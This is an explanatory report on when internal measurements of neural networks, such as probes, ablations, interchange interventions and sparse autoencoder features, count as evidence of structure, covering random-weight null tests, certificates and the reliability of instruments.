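# Structural certificates for neural networks: when an internal measurement counts as evidence about a model's structure

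## What a claim about a network's internal structure is

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers measure things inside a network and use them to make structural claims, which are conclusions about how the network computes or how it is organised inside. "The model adds correctly" is a claim about behaviour, while "The model adds by carrying digits" is a structural claim, which can be false even if the model gets every sum right. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person might use simple carries, and researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

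Researchers can look up every number in a network and rerun it as often as they like. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that knowing every low-level detail does not explain the system as a whole. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. A structural claim is meant to be explanatorily faithful.

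### Networks and the instruments for studying them

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers a layer produces on a particular input are its activations, and a unit, or neuron, is a place in the layer that holds one of them.

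Most large language models are transformers. A transformer has a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to these numbers. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions, for example from a name early in a sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word.

An instrument is any procedure that turns weights or activations into a number or a label. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations. An ablation removes a component, often by setting its activation to zero, to measure how the output changes. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input (the donor input), to test whether the output changes accordingly.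 A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express activations as sums of a few directions, called features.

A circuit is a set of components that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. For example, an image model's circuit for "crocodile" might contain filters for scales, sharp teeth and long snouts (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, *Certified Circuits*, 2026). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, the circuits programme took shape around 2020, and by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of weights.

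Researchers disagree about which parts of a network a structural claim should name. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several kinds of thing, that attention heads show the same mixture, and that whole layers seem too coarse a unit. Sparse autoencoders are one response to this problem. Cammarata disputes the premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The essay presents its general thesis as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, many claims could name neurons directly, without a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

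### Same behaviour, different structure

A network's behaviour does not determine its structure. For example, network A has two relu units and computes relu(x) + relu(−x), while network B has one relu unit and a direct path from input to output, and computes 2relu(x) − x. Both return |x| on every input. At x = 3, A gives 3 + 0 and B gives 6 − 3. At x = −3, both give 0 + 3.

A and B compute the same function because relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. Replacing relu(−x) with relu(x) − x in A's formula gives B's. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that in networks with one hidden layer of relu units, only one class of function-preserving changes exists beyond the obvious ones, such as reordering or rescaling units, and that class comes from this identity. Networks of different depths can also compute the same function. *Complete Identification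 of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a pair in which one network has one hidden layer and the other has two.

No record of inputs and outputs, however long, can distinguish A from B, but an experimenter can tell them apart by removing the relu(x) unit and testing a single well-chosen input.

| Input | A intact | B intact | A without relu(x) | B without relu(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
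| x = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| x = −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At x = −3 the unit's activation is already zero, so removing it changes nothing in either network. An interchange intervention also distinguishes the two networks. If we run both on x = 3 but give the relu(x) unit the activation it has at x = 5, A returns 5, the correct answer for the donor input, while B returns 10 − 3 = 7, which is correct for neither input.

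Larger networks differ in the same way. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one step at a time) that tracked whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the number of hidden units carrying the answer varied. In two training runs of one language model, identical except for the random seed, the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer had one head in one run and five in the other, with task accuracies of 99% and 97%. These two runs are a looser example than A and B because they don't compute exactly the same function, but you could infer little about this structural difference from accuracy alone.

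### Four kinds of claim

Structural claims vary in strength, and the same wording ("the model represents x here") is often used for claims of several strengths at once, so it helps to distinguish four levels of strength.

The weakest claim is that a property is readable from the activations, which observation alone can establish. For example, |x| is readable on positive inputs from the relu(x) unit, which holds 3 when x is 3. This is true of both A and B. The unit's activations are identical in the two networks, so any probe on it must give identical results. The results would be the same even if the unit's outgoing weight were zero and the unit affected nothing.

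A further claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that its output depends on it. Observation is not enough to establish this, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, because something in an earlier layer may influence both the activation and the output, so that they vary together although neither affects the other. The experimenter has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. The ablation at x = 3 does this, and it shows that the relu(x) unit affects the output in both A and B. Ablating a unit with an outgoing weight of zero would show no effect.

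Sufficiency is the claim that a set of components produces the behaviour by itself. It requires that intervening on those components change the output to the correct value, not just a different one, for every input the claim covers. On positive inputs, the relu(x) unit is sufficient in A, where the interchange intervention gave the correct value, 5. B also uses this unit, but the unit is not sufficient there, and the intervention gave 7.

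The strongest of the four claims is that nothing else contributes. Suppose a network answers "positive" whenever two identical relu(x) units add up to more than zero. At x = 3 the sum is 6. Removing one unit reduces it to 3, but the answer stays the same. Each unit is sufficient, so neither is the only mechanism. The example also shows that an ablation without effect does not prove a component idle, since another component may be sufficient without it. Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap between existence and uniqueness. Finding one sufficient circuit does not show whether other pathways would work equally well, and to exclude them a researcher must first specify which alternatives to consider.

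That makes the claim hard to establish. One working set is enough to show sufficiency, but a claim about everything else has to cover all the components outside the set and their combinations. He and colleagues chose 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, for their influence and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on sentences in which the model must pick the right name. The model has 144 heads in total, which form about 10<sup>43</sup> subsets, far too many to test one by one.

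In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the methods support. They judged the strength of a claim by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Some authors use these verbs by convention, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

### Three demands on a measurement

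Even a modest claim can rest on a bad measurement. Three requirements for measurements come from separate literatures, and each guards against a different error.

Linearity requires something to be additive. Depending on the author, this may be the function that reads a property, the effects of interventions, or the measurement itself. For probes, the requirement guards against a probe that computes the property itself instead of reading it from the network. A probe with its own relu units can compute |x| from the raw input, whereas a linear probe can recover |x| in network A only at the layer that holds relu(x) and relu(−x). However, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) treats linearity as a property to require when it suits a particular user, rather than as a first principle.

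Scale invariance requires that a measurement stay the same when only an irrelevant scale changes. In network A, multiplying the weight into the relu(x) unit by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 leaves the output the same on every input. But at x = 3 the unit's activation rises from 3 to 30, so an instrument that ranks units by activation size will place it far above its partner. That ranking reflects a choice of units rather than a fact about the network. Cut-offs on size can mislead in a similar way. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) report in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* that a threshold on the length of feature vectors was enough to produce an apparent 24.8% failure of a well-known regularity.

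Null separation requires a measurement to give clearly different results on the real network and on a null model. A null model lacks the claimed structure but keeps other properties; one example is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Without this comparison, researchers may credit training with a pattern that the architecture, the data or the instrument would have produced anyway. Joshi and colleagues note that automated scores for how well a written description fits a feature can be high even on random structure.

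### What authors mean by "certificate"

A certificate is a result that supports a structural claim under stated conditions. The word has at least three uses in the literature, and they offer very different amounts of assurance.

Some authors mean a proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds on neural network verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a continuous region, whereas testing can only sample some of them. The resulting circuits provably agree with the full model throughout such a region, and the experiments cover vision models. A sound proof can still establish very little. Tajfar and Tajfar prove conditions under which a feature judged "recovered" must remain so after a given change in the learned directions. In their experiments with small sparse dictionaries, the certificates were never wrong, but they gave no informative guarantee for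 any feature from one training run to another. At the standard threshold, 55% of the features changed status across three random seeds.

Others use "certificate" to mean a test with bounded error. He and colleagues treat a certificate as a stopping rule. The experimenter keeps intervening on the network until the evidence is strong enough, and asserts a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the network's mechanism. Anani and colleagues combine a theorem with a test of this sort. They rerun a circuit-finding method on many random subsamples of a dataset, keep the components that it selects consistently, and guarantee with confidence 1 − α that these components would remain after a limited number of additions, deletions or substitutions in the data. This certifies that the circuit is stable, but a stable circuit could still leave out part of the mechanism.

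In the loosest sense, "certified" means having passed a set of checks. One certifying check in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is that a particular instrument gives the same verdict on raw and rescaled activations. Such a check can expose a faulty instrument, but it does not quantify the probability that the final claim is false.

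A certificate's stated conditions matter as much as its type. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a procedure that starts from a class of candidate mechanisms and intervenes until the surviving candidates agree. All 53,496 runs in which the class contained the true mechanism ended in a correct certificate. When no candidate matched the network, the surviving candidates still agreed in every white-box run at one setting, and all the resulting certificates were void.

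### What counts as sufficient evidence

Researchers also differ on what evidence should settle a structural claim. On the interventional view, which He and colleagues develop, a claim stands when changes to the network's components have the effects it predicts. On the statistical view, a finding is an estimate that needs a margin of error and must beat the result from an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a framework of this kind.

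On the calibration view, an instrument must first recover structure already known to be present, because, as Reblitz-Richardson warns, a broken instrument returns a plausible number rather than an error. On the explanatory view, the test of an account of a network is what one can derive from it. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes an algorithm that would estimate a network's average behaviour from an explanation, even one that may be too large for any person to follow. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports a first case, in which estimates for wide networks with random weights were more accurate than sampling and were made without running the networks. On the pragmatic view, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and co-authors, a measurement is worthwhile if it helps people succeed at well-chosen practical tasks.

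## The statistical view: a finding must beat what an untrained network gives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis on the scans. According to the analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

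*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* retells this story because interpretability methods also produce findings in untrained networks. In its example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. They looked for directions in the activations that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and some passed the 5% significance threshold. A correction for multiple tests would remove these findings, as it would for the salmon. Other findings are harder to remove because they beat chance by a wide margin, even though they are no better than what the same method finds in random weights.

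### Explanations as estimates

The paper treats explanations as estimates because interpretability methods use a limited sample of inputs and interventions and often involve random choices, so a second run can give a different answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. With 131,000 features on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, runs with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. The features from a single run are therefore one sample from a range of possible results.

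An estimate needs a margin of error. If a probe classifies 80% of 1,000 test sentences correctly, the choice of sentences alone gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't include variation from the random seed, the training data or the method's settings, which may matter far more for a sparse autoencoder. To include them, the researcher has to vary each one and rerun the method.

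An estimate also needs a stated alternative to compare it with. A probe accuracy of 80% looks good next to the 50% expected from guessing, but much less so if the same kind of probe gets 79% from a network with random weights. Researchers in other sciences often struggle to build such a comparison, but in interpretability it is easy, because anyone with the model can copy it and randomize the copy's weights.

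*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalizes this. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations and a measure of error. The risk of an explanation is its average error over the questions. For interchange interventions, a question might be "What will the network output if this activation comes from that donor input?", with an error of 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. An explanation that predicts 90 of 100 such interventions correctly has an estimated risk of 0.1. If even the best explanation in the class has a high risk, the class is wrong for this network. The paper asks researchers to be able to state their choices, but not to write them in formal notation. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

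### The test, step by step

Suppose a researcher claims that training taught a network to represent sentiment in a certain layer, and the evidence is a probe with 80% accuracy. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a statistic, which is one number for how well the explanation fits. Here it is the probe's accuracy on sentences outside its training set. For a circuit it could be how closely the circuit's outputs match those of the full network.
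2. Build B null networks, for example B copies with fresh random weights.
3. Rerun the whole method on each null network, training a new probe every time, and record the scores.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real score) / (B + 1).

With B = 99 and no null score as high as 80%, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If three of the null networks reach 80% or more, p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04. With B = 19, p cannot go below 1/20 = 0.05, however good the probe is.

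The ones are added because the real network counts as one of the candidates. If training had made no difference to the statistic, the real network would be another draw, and its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It would rank first with probability 1/100 and in the top four with probability 4/100, which are the p-values above. (Ties can only make p larger.) When training made no difference, a researcher who accepts findings with p at or below 0.05 will therefore accept one at most 5% of the time. This holds for any B, though more null networks allow smaller p-values and make a real difference easier to detect.

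A p-value can be small even when the effect is small. If 99 null networks all score between 78.0% and 78.4%, a trained network that scores 79% gets p = 0.01, although training added less than one point. Researchers should report that difference along with the p-value.

### Repeating the search

The researcher has to repeat the whole procedure that produced the result on each null network. Suppose the researcher tried probes on 12 layers and reported the best one. If each layer has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. To correct for this, the researcher can probe all 12 layers of every null network too and keep the best score from each. The researcher could instead test each layer separately at a stricter threshold of 0.05/12, about 0.004, but reaching a p-value that low takes at least 239 null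 networks.

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) show how much a search can inflate a score. They look for single dimensions of the residual stream whose sign indicates whether a word belongs to a concept such as animals. A dimension's score is (1 + |p − q|)/2, where p is the share of the concept's words on which the dimension is positive and q is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. A dimension that has nothing to do with animals should score about 0.5. But they report the best dimension for each concept, and one of their models has 2,560 dimensions. When they repeated the search for 100 random sets of 50 words, the 95th percentile of the best score was between 0.63 and 0.65, depending on the model. So a best score of 0.62 would be unremarkable, even though it is well above 0.5. The best scores for real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88.

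The same effect can distort metrics that test whether a representation has recovered known factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tests several such metrics on null encoders, which output random numbers unrelated to the data and should therefore score zero. One common metric, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each true factor with a different learned dimension to make the correlations as high as possible, then averages them. With n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. If there are m learned dimensions, the largest of a factor's m correlations with them is about √(2 ln m / n) by chance. A null encoder therefore scores roughly this much when m is much larger than the number of factors.

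For example, if a model has m = 4,096 dimensions and there are n = 300 labelled samples, the natural logarithm of m is 8.32, so the formula gives √(16.64/300), or about 0.24. With 10,000 samples it gives about 0.04.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues conclude that the ratio m/n controls the problem, and they call the metric unreliable once this ratio reaches 0.1. Their formula doesn't support that rule. At a ratio of 0.1, it gives 0.21 for 10 dimensions and 100 samples but 0.04 for 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples. The formula is also too low in their own small experiments, where noise scored about 0.83 at a setting for which they calculate 0.48. They attribute the gap to approximations that are loose at small sizes. Running the null encoder at the study's own m and n is safer than relying on the ratio or the formula. One metric, the share of variance that a regression explains on held-out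 data, stayed near zero throughout, because a chance match in the training samples fails on new ones.

### Which null tests which claim

Random weights are only one way to build a null model, and the claim that a null tests depends on what it destroys.

| Null | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture, input data | Everything learned | Training produced the finding |
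| Random layers, trained word vectors | Architecture, data, word vectors | What the layers learned | The layers add to what the word vectors hold |
| One layer reinitialised | All other layers | What that layer learned | The finding depends on that layer |
| Rotated activations | Distances, angles, anything a linear function can read | The role of individual units | Particular units matter |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The link between input and property | The probe does more than fit noise |
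| Early checkpoint | Training up to that point | Later learning | The structure appeared later in training |

Rotation, for example, can leave the claimed structure in place. The small network A from the previous section has two units, relu(x) and relu(−x), and their activations are (3, 0) at x = 3 and (0, 3) at x = −3. A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into about (2.1, −2.1) and (2.1, 2.1). A linear probe can recover |x| equally well before and after, since the first rotated coordinate is |x| divided by √2. A researcher who used rotation as the null for this probe would always find no difference. But if the claim is that one unit responds only to positive inputs, rotation is the right null, because both rotated coordinates also respond to negative inputs.

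Shuffled labels, by contrast, are too easy to beat. A probe trained with the true labels on a random network often beats the same probe trained with shuffled labels, because the input contains information about the property and the random layers pass some of it on. Beating this null can show that the probe found a real regularity, but the regularity may have nothing to do with the network's training.

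Reinitialising one layer is harder to interpret. Later layers receive activations unlike any in training, so a score measured there may drop because of general damage. If an early checkpoint already contains the structure, failing to beat it is evidence only that the structure formed early.

These comparisons don't require retraining the model. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several of them, including rotation and reinitialising a layer, take a single run of the network or less. The method still has to be rerun on every null, which is quick for a linear probe but takes a lot of compute for a large sparse autoencoder.

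### How existing methods do

The first well-known failure concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights and found that some of these maps still looked plausible. Around the same time, researchers found that probes could recover linguistic properties with surprising accuracy from randomised representations.

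In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes. They gave each word a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. If a probe gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, memorising could account for much of its success. The control task is stricter than ordinary shuffled labels because a word keeps its label every time it appears. However, it tests the probe's capacity, not whether the network learned anything.

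*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the full test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks in each case. The first predicts sentiment from BERT's activations, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks. A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence shows whether the sentence contains words like "awful". The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it, so the result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

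The second probe predicts parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat always guessing the most common answer. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe can get most answers right from the word alone.

The third probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Researchers have used similar results as evidence that language models build a map of the world. The null networks kept the trained word vectors but randomised the layers. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about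 25 standard deviations. The trained layers therefore add geographical information, but much of the "map" is already in the word vectors.

Sparse autoencoders have had the most thorough check of this kind. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of several randomised versions of the same models. For each of 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on the text that activated the feature most. The language model then saw new text with certain words marked, and judged from the description whether the marked words activate the feature. The score measures how well these judgements separate correct marks from incorrect ones, and 0.5 is chance.

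In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, and the score fell to near chance. The metric can therefore detect a lack of structure in the input but not a lack of training. In the smallest models, however, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, which fits an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which the scores distinguished the two.

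The features themselves differed. One feature from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaching and medical simulators and in an advertisement for running shoes. A description such as "the word 'trainers'" is accurate and will score well, but the network has learned no concept behind it. Heap and colleagues measured how abstract each feature was by the entropy of its activation over different words, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random networks. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions. The comparison therefore counts against using the average description score as evidence of learned concepts, but the measure of abstraction does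 distinguish the two kinds of network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the instrument and left the model alone. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, but fixed some of their parts at random starting values. In one version the feature directions stayed random, and in another the patterns that activate each feature did. A third version let the directions move a limited distance from their starting points. These baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders:

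| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Match between features and descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is evidence that the usual scores are a poor measure of whether an autoencoder has found the right directions. But the third version is a weaker null than it sounds, because training could still change its directions substantially. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, and a direction of length 1 at that limit can have a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting point.

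Methods that use interventions also need a null. Distributed alignment search starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for a part of the network's activations that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables. It learns a rotation of the activations such that interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates have the effects the algorithm predicts. Because it searches many rotations for one that scores well, a high score is weaker evidence than it would be for a location fixed in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this family can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. If the mapping between algorithm and network is flexible enough, the score can be high even though the network doesn't implement the algorithm. The appropriate check is to repeat the whole search on networks with random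 weights and compare the scores on interventions that the search did not use. Researchers usually report the score without a margin of error or a null.

Some findings do beat what an untrained network gives. Nalagatla and colleagues repeated their search for concept-related dimensions on three language models with random weights. Scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for these models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models in the same check. (The trained models scored 0.85 to 0.88 in the main results, but those scores should not be mixed with the ones from this check.) They count a concept as discoverable if a dimension scores at least 0.75. None of the 175 concepts reached this level in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third.

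The gap is large, but the researchers used only one random network per model. In the test above, this means B = 1, so p cannot go below 1/2. Even if we treat the three models as independent tests, the trained networks would all beat their random counterparts by luck one time in eight. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the result is consistent over many concepts, but with 19 or more random networks per model, p could reach 0.05 or lower. Running them would take little compute because the method needs no training. In the same paper, plots of all the dimensions across the layers formed a diamond lattice, which the researchers stopped attributing to training when they found it in random networks too.

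### Structure in random networks

One objection to the statistical view is that a random network has real structure of its own, so a high score for it may be correct. Consider a layer of ten relu units that receive a single input x through random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative. If at least one weight is positive and one negative, a linear probe can read |x| from the layer exactly, by rescaling those two units and adding them. This fails only if all ten weights have the same sign, which happens once in 512 cases. Nearly every null network therefore scores as well as a trained layer from which |x| is readable, so the trained layer gets a p-value near 1 even though |x| can be read from all of these networks.

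Heap and colleagues raise this point about their own results. Suppose that each input to a network combines a few directions out of a large set, as may be the case for text, where most concepts are absent from most sentences. Such an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives WDz, which changes the directions but not z, so a sparse autoencoder could recover z from a random layer as well as from a trained one. Random networks may also create sparsity themselves. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found that the outputs were almost as sparse when the inputs were plain noise as when they had this structure. They leave open whether preserved or created sparsity explains the results for transformers.

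The objection is correct, and it limits what a failed test means. If a finding doesn't beat random weights, the property may still be readable, but the researcher can't claim that training put it there or draw conclusions that depend on that claim, such as that the model has learned a concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same argument about parts of speech, where the quantity of interest is how much the trained model adds to what random layers pass on. Training seems to add a lot in chess. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be sparse in the input.

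A finding can also beat the null for an uninteresting reason. Training changes many things about a network, including the overall size of its weights. Heap and colleagues used two kinds of random network, the model before training and the trained model with each weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. On several measures, the second kind was closer to the trained model than the first, especially in the total size of the feature activations in larger models. An instrument that responds to the size of the weights could therefore distinguish a trained network from the same network before training without detecting any learned structure. Matching the size of the weights rules out only this explanation.

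A small p-value thus rejects only one specific alternative, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of dead salmons "a low bar". If a sentiment probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, training has made sentiment easier to read. The network may still not use it, and several incompatible explanations of the mechanism may pass the same test. The test also doesn't work in every setting, because random networks sometimes score so close to the maximum that a trained one cannot score clearly higher.

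A more specific null would be a trained network that lacks only the structure in question. This is feasible for a small network with a single task, since a researcher can train a second network on data that lacks the relevant pattern. A large language model would need another full training run, and it is unclear how anyone could remove sentiment from the training text without changing anything else.

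## The calibration view: an instrument must first recover structure that is known

A null model shows what an instrument returns when the structure is missing, but not whether the instrument would respond if the structure were there. Suppose a bug makes a probe return about 50% accuracy on every network. The probe will never produce a false finding, because it never beats a null, but a researcher who trusts it will conclude that trained networks represent nothing. To catch the bug, the researcher needs a positive control, which is a case where the structure is already known to be present. On the calibration view, a result counts as evidence only if the instrument has passed such a control.

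### Reliability and validity

*Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) defines reliability as the degree to which measures are consistent, and validity as the degree to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. A reliable instrument can still be invalid. For example, ranking the units of network A by activation size gives the same order every time, but rescaling the weights changes the order without changing what the network computes.

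Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the true scores of a set of circuits have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. Doubling the number of test prompts halves the error variance and raises reliability to about 0.89. If the instrument also adds 0.3 to every score, the variances stay the same, and so does reliability. Adding more prompts will not reveal this constant error.

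### Criteria for an instrument

The most detailed list of criteria comes from Mechanistic Validity, a website that adapts the standard types of validity from other sciences to claims about circuits. It lists no author and seems to have no accompanying paper, so it should be treated as a proposal. The field has no agreed alternative. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for shared guidelines and describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but the two papers' methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

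Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* (2026) sets six criteria for instruments:

| Criterion | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Reliability | At least 0.7 between two samples of prompts, or a 95% interval no wider than 0.10 |
| Invariance | Scores comparable across model sizes |
| Baseline separation | More than 0.10 above the score for random vectors, with an untrained model as a further baseline |
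| Sensitivity | Ranks known circuits above known non-circuits at least 80% of the time, with an average precision of at least 0.5 |
| Calibration | A published value of the same metric to compare with |
| Construct coverage | Different scores for things that should differ |

This report places positive controls under sensitivity because "calibration" on the site means only comparison with published values. Sensitivity needs two conditions because circuits are small. Suppose 12 of a model's 144 attention heads form a circuit, and an instrument flags 11 of them along with about 10% of the other 132. It has missed only one head in the circuit, but 13 of the 24 heads it flags are outside the circuit.

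Construct coverage is about the gap between what an instrument's name implies and what it measures. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M6 — Construct Coverage* uses faithfulness as an example. The word suggests that a circuit implements the same mapping from inputs to outputs as the full model, but the usual score only shows that the two give similar outputs on the chosen prompts.

The cut-offs deserve less trust than the questions behind them. The site states that an instrument with reliability below 0.7 contributes more noise than signal, but by its own formula that happens below 0.5. Barez and colleagues, who propose a different evaluation framework, concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need empirical calibration. Even well-known results fall short of the criteria. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* examines a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that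 picks the right name in a sentence. It rates the circuit's measurements "Partial" and identifies reliability and calibration as the weakest points.

### How reliable are automatic feature descriptions?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the reliability of the scores that researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders. These are description scores of the kind that Heap and colleagues compared between trained and random networks. If such a score belongs to the feature, it should survive arbitrary changes in how the description is written and tested.

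They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 active features per experiment. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts from a collection, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. For each of these they computed the intraclass correlation, which has the same form as reliability:

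ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes from one condition to another. If the standard deviation is 0.2 between features and 0.1 within them, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If the standard deviation between features is only 0.05, the ICC falls to 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2. A low ICC can therefore mean that the scores are noisy or that the features are much alike, and either makes a ranking of the features unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

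They tested four scores. For simulation, the language model predicts how active the feature is at each word. Detection asks it which texts activate the feature, and fuzzing whether marked words do, as in the study by Heap and colleagues. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all belong to the described concept. The ICCs for Pythia-160M were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
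|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is near zero. Most scores stay stable when the wording changes, but none do when new examples are drawn from the same collection. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would, or less.

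For every score and both models, the choices in the procedure together explained more variance than the autoencoder's architecture. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. The architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%. A paper that compares two architectures on one draw from one collection may be reporting a difference between samples.

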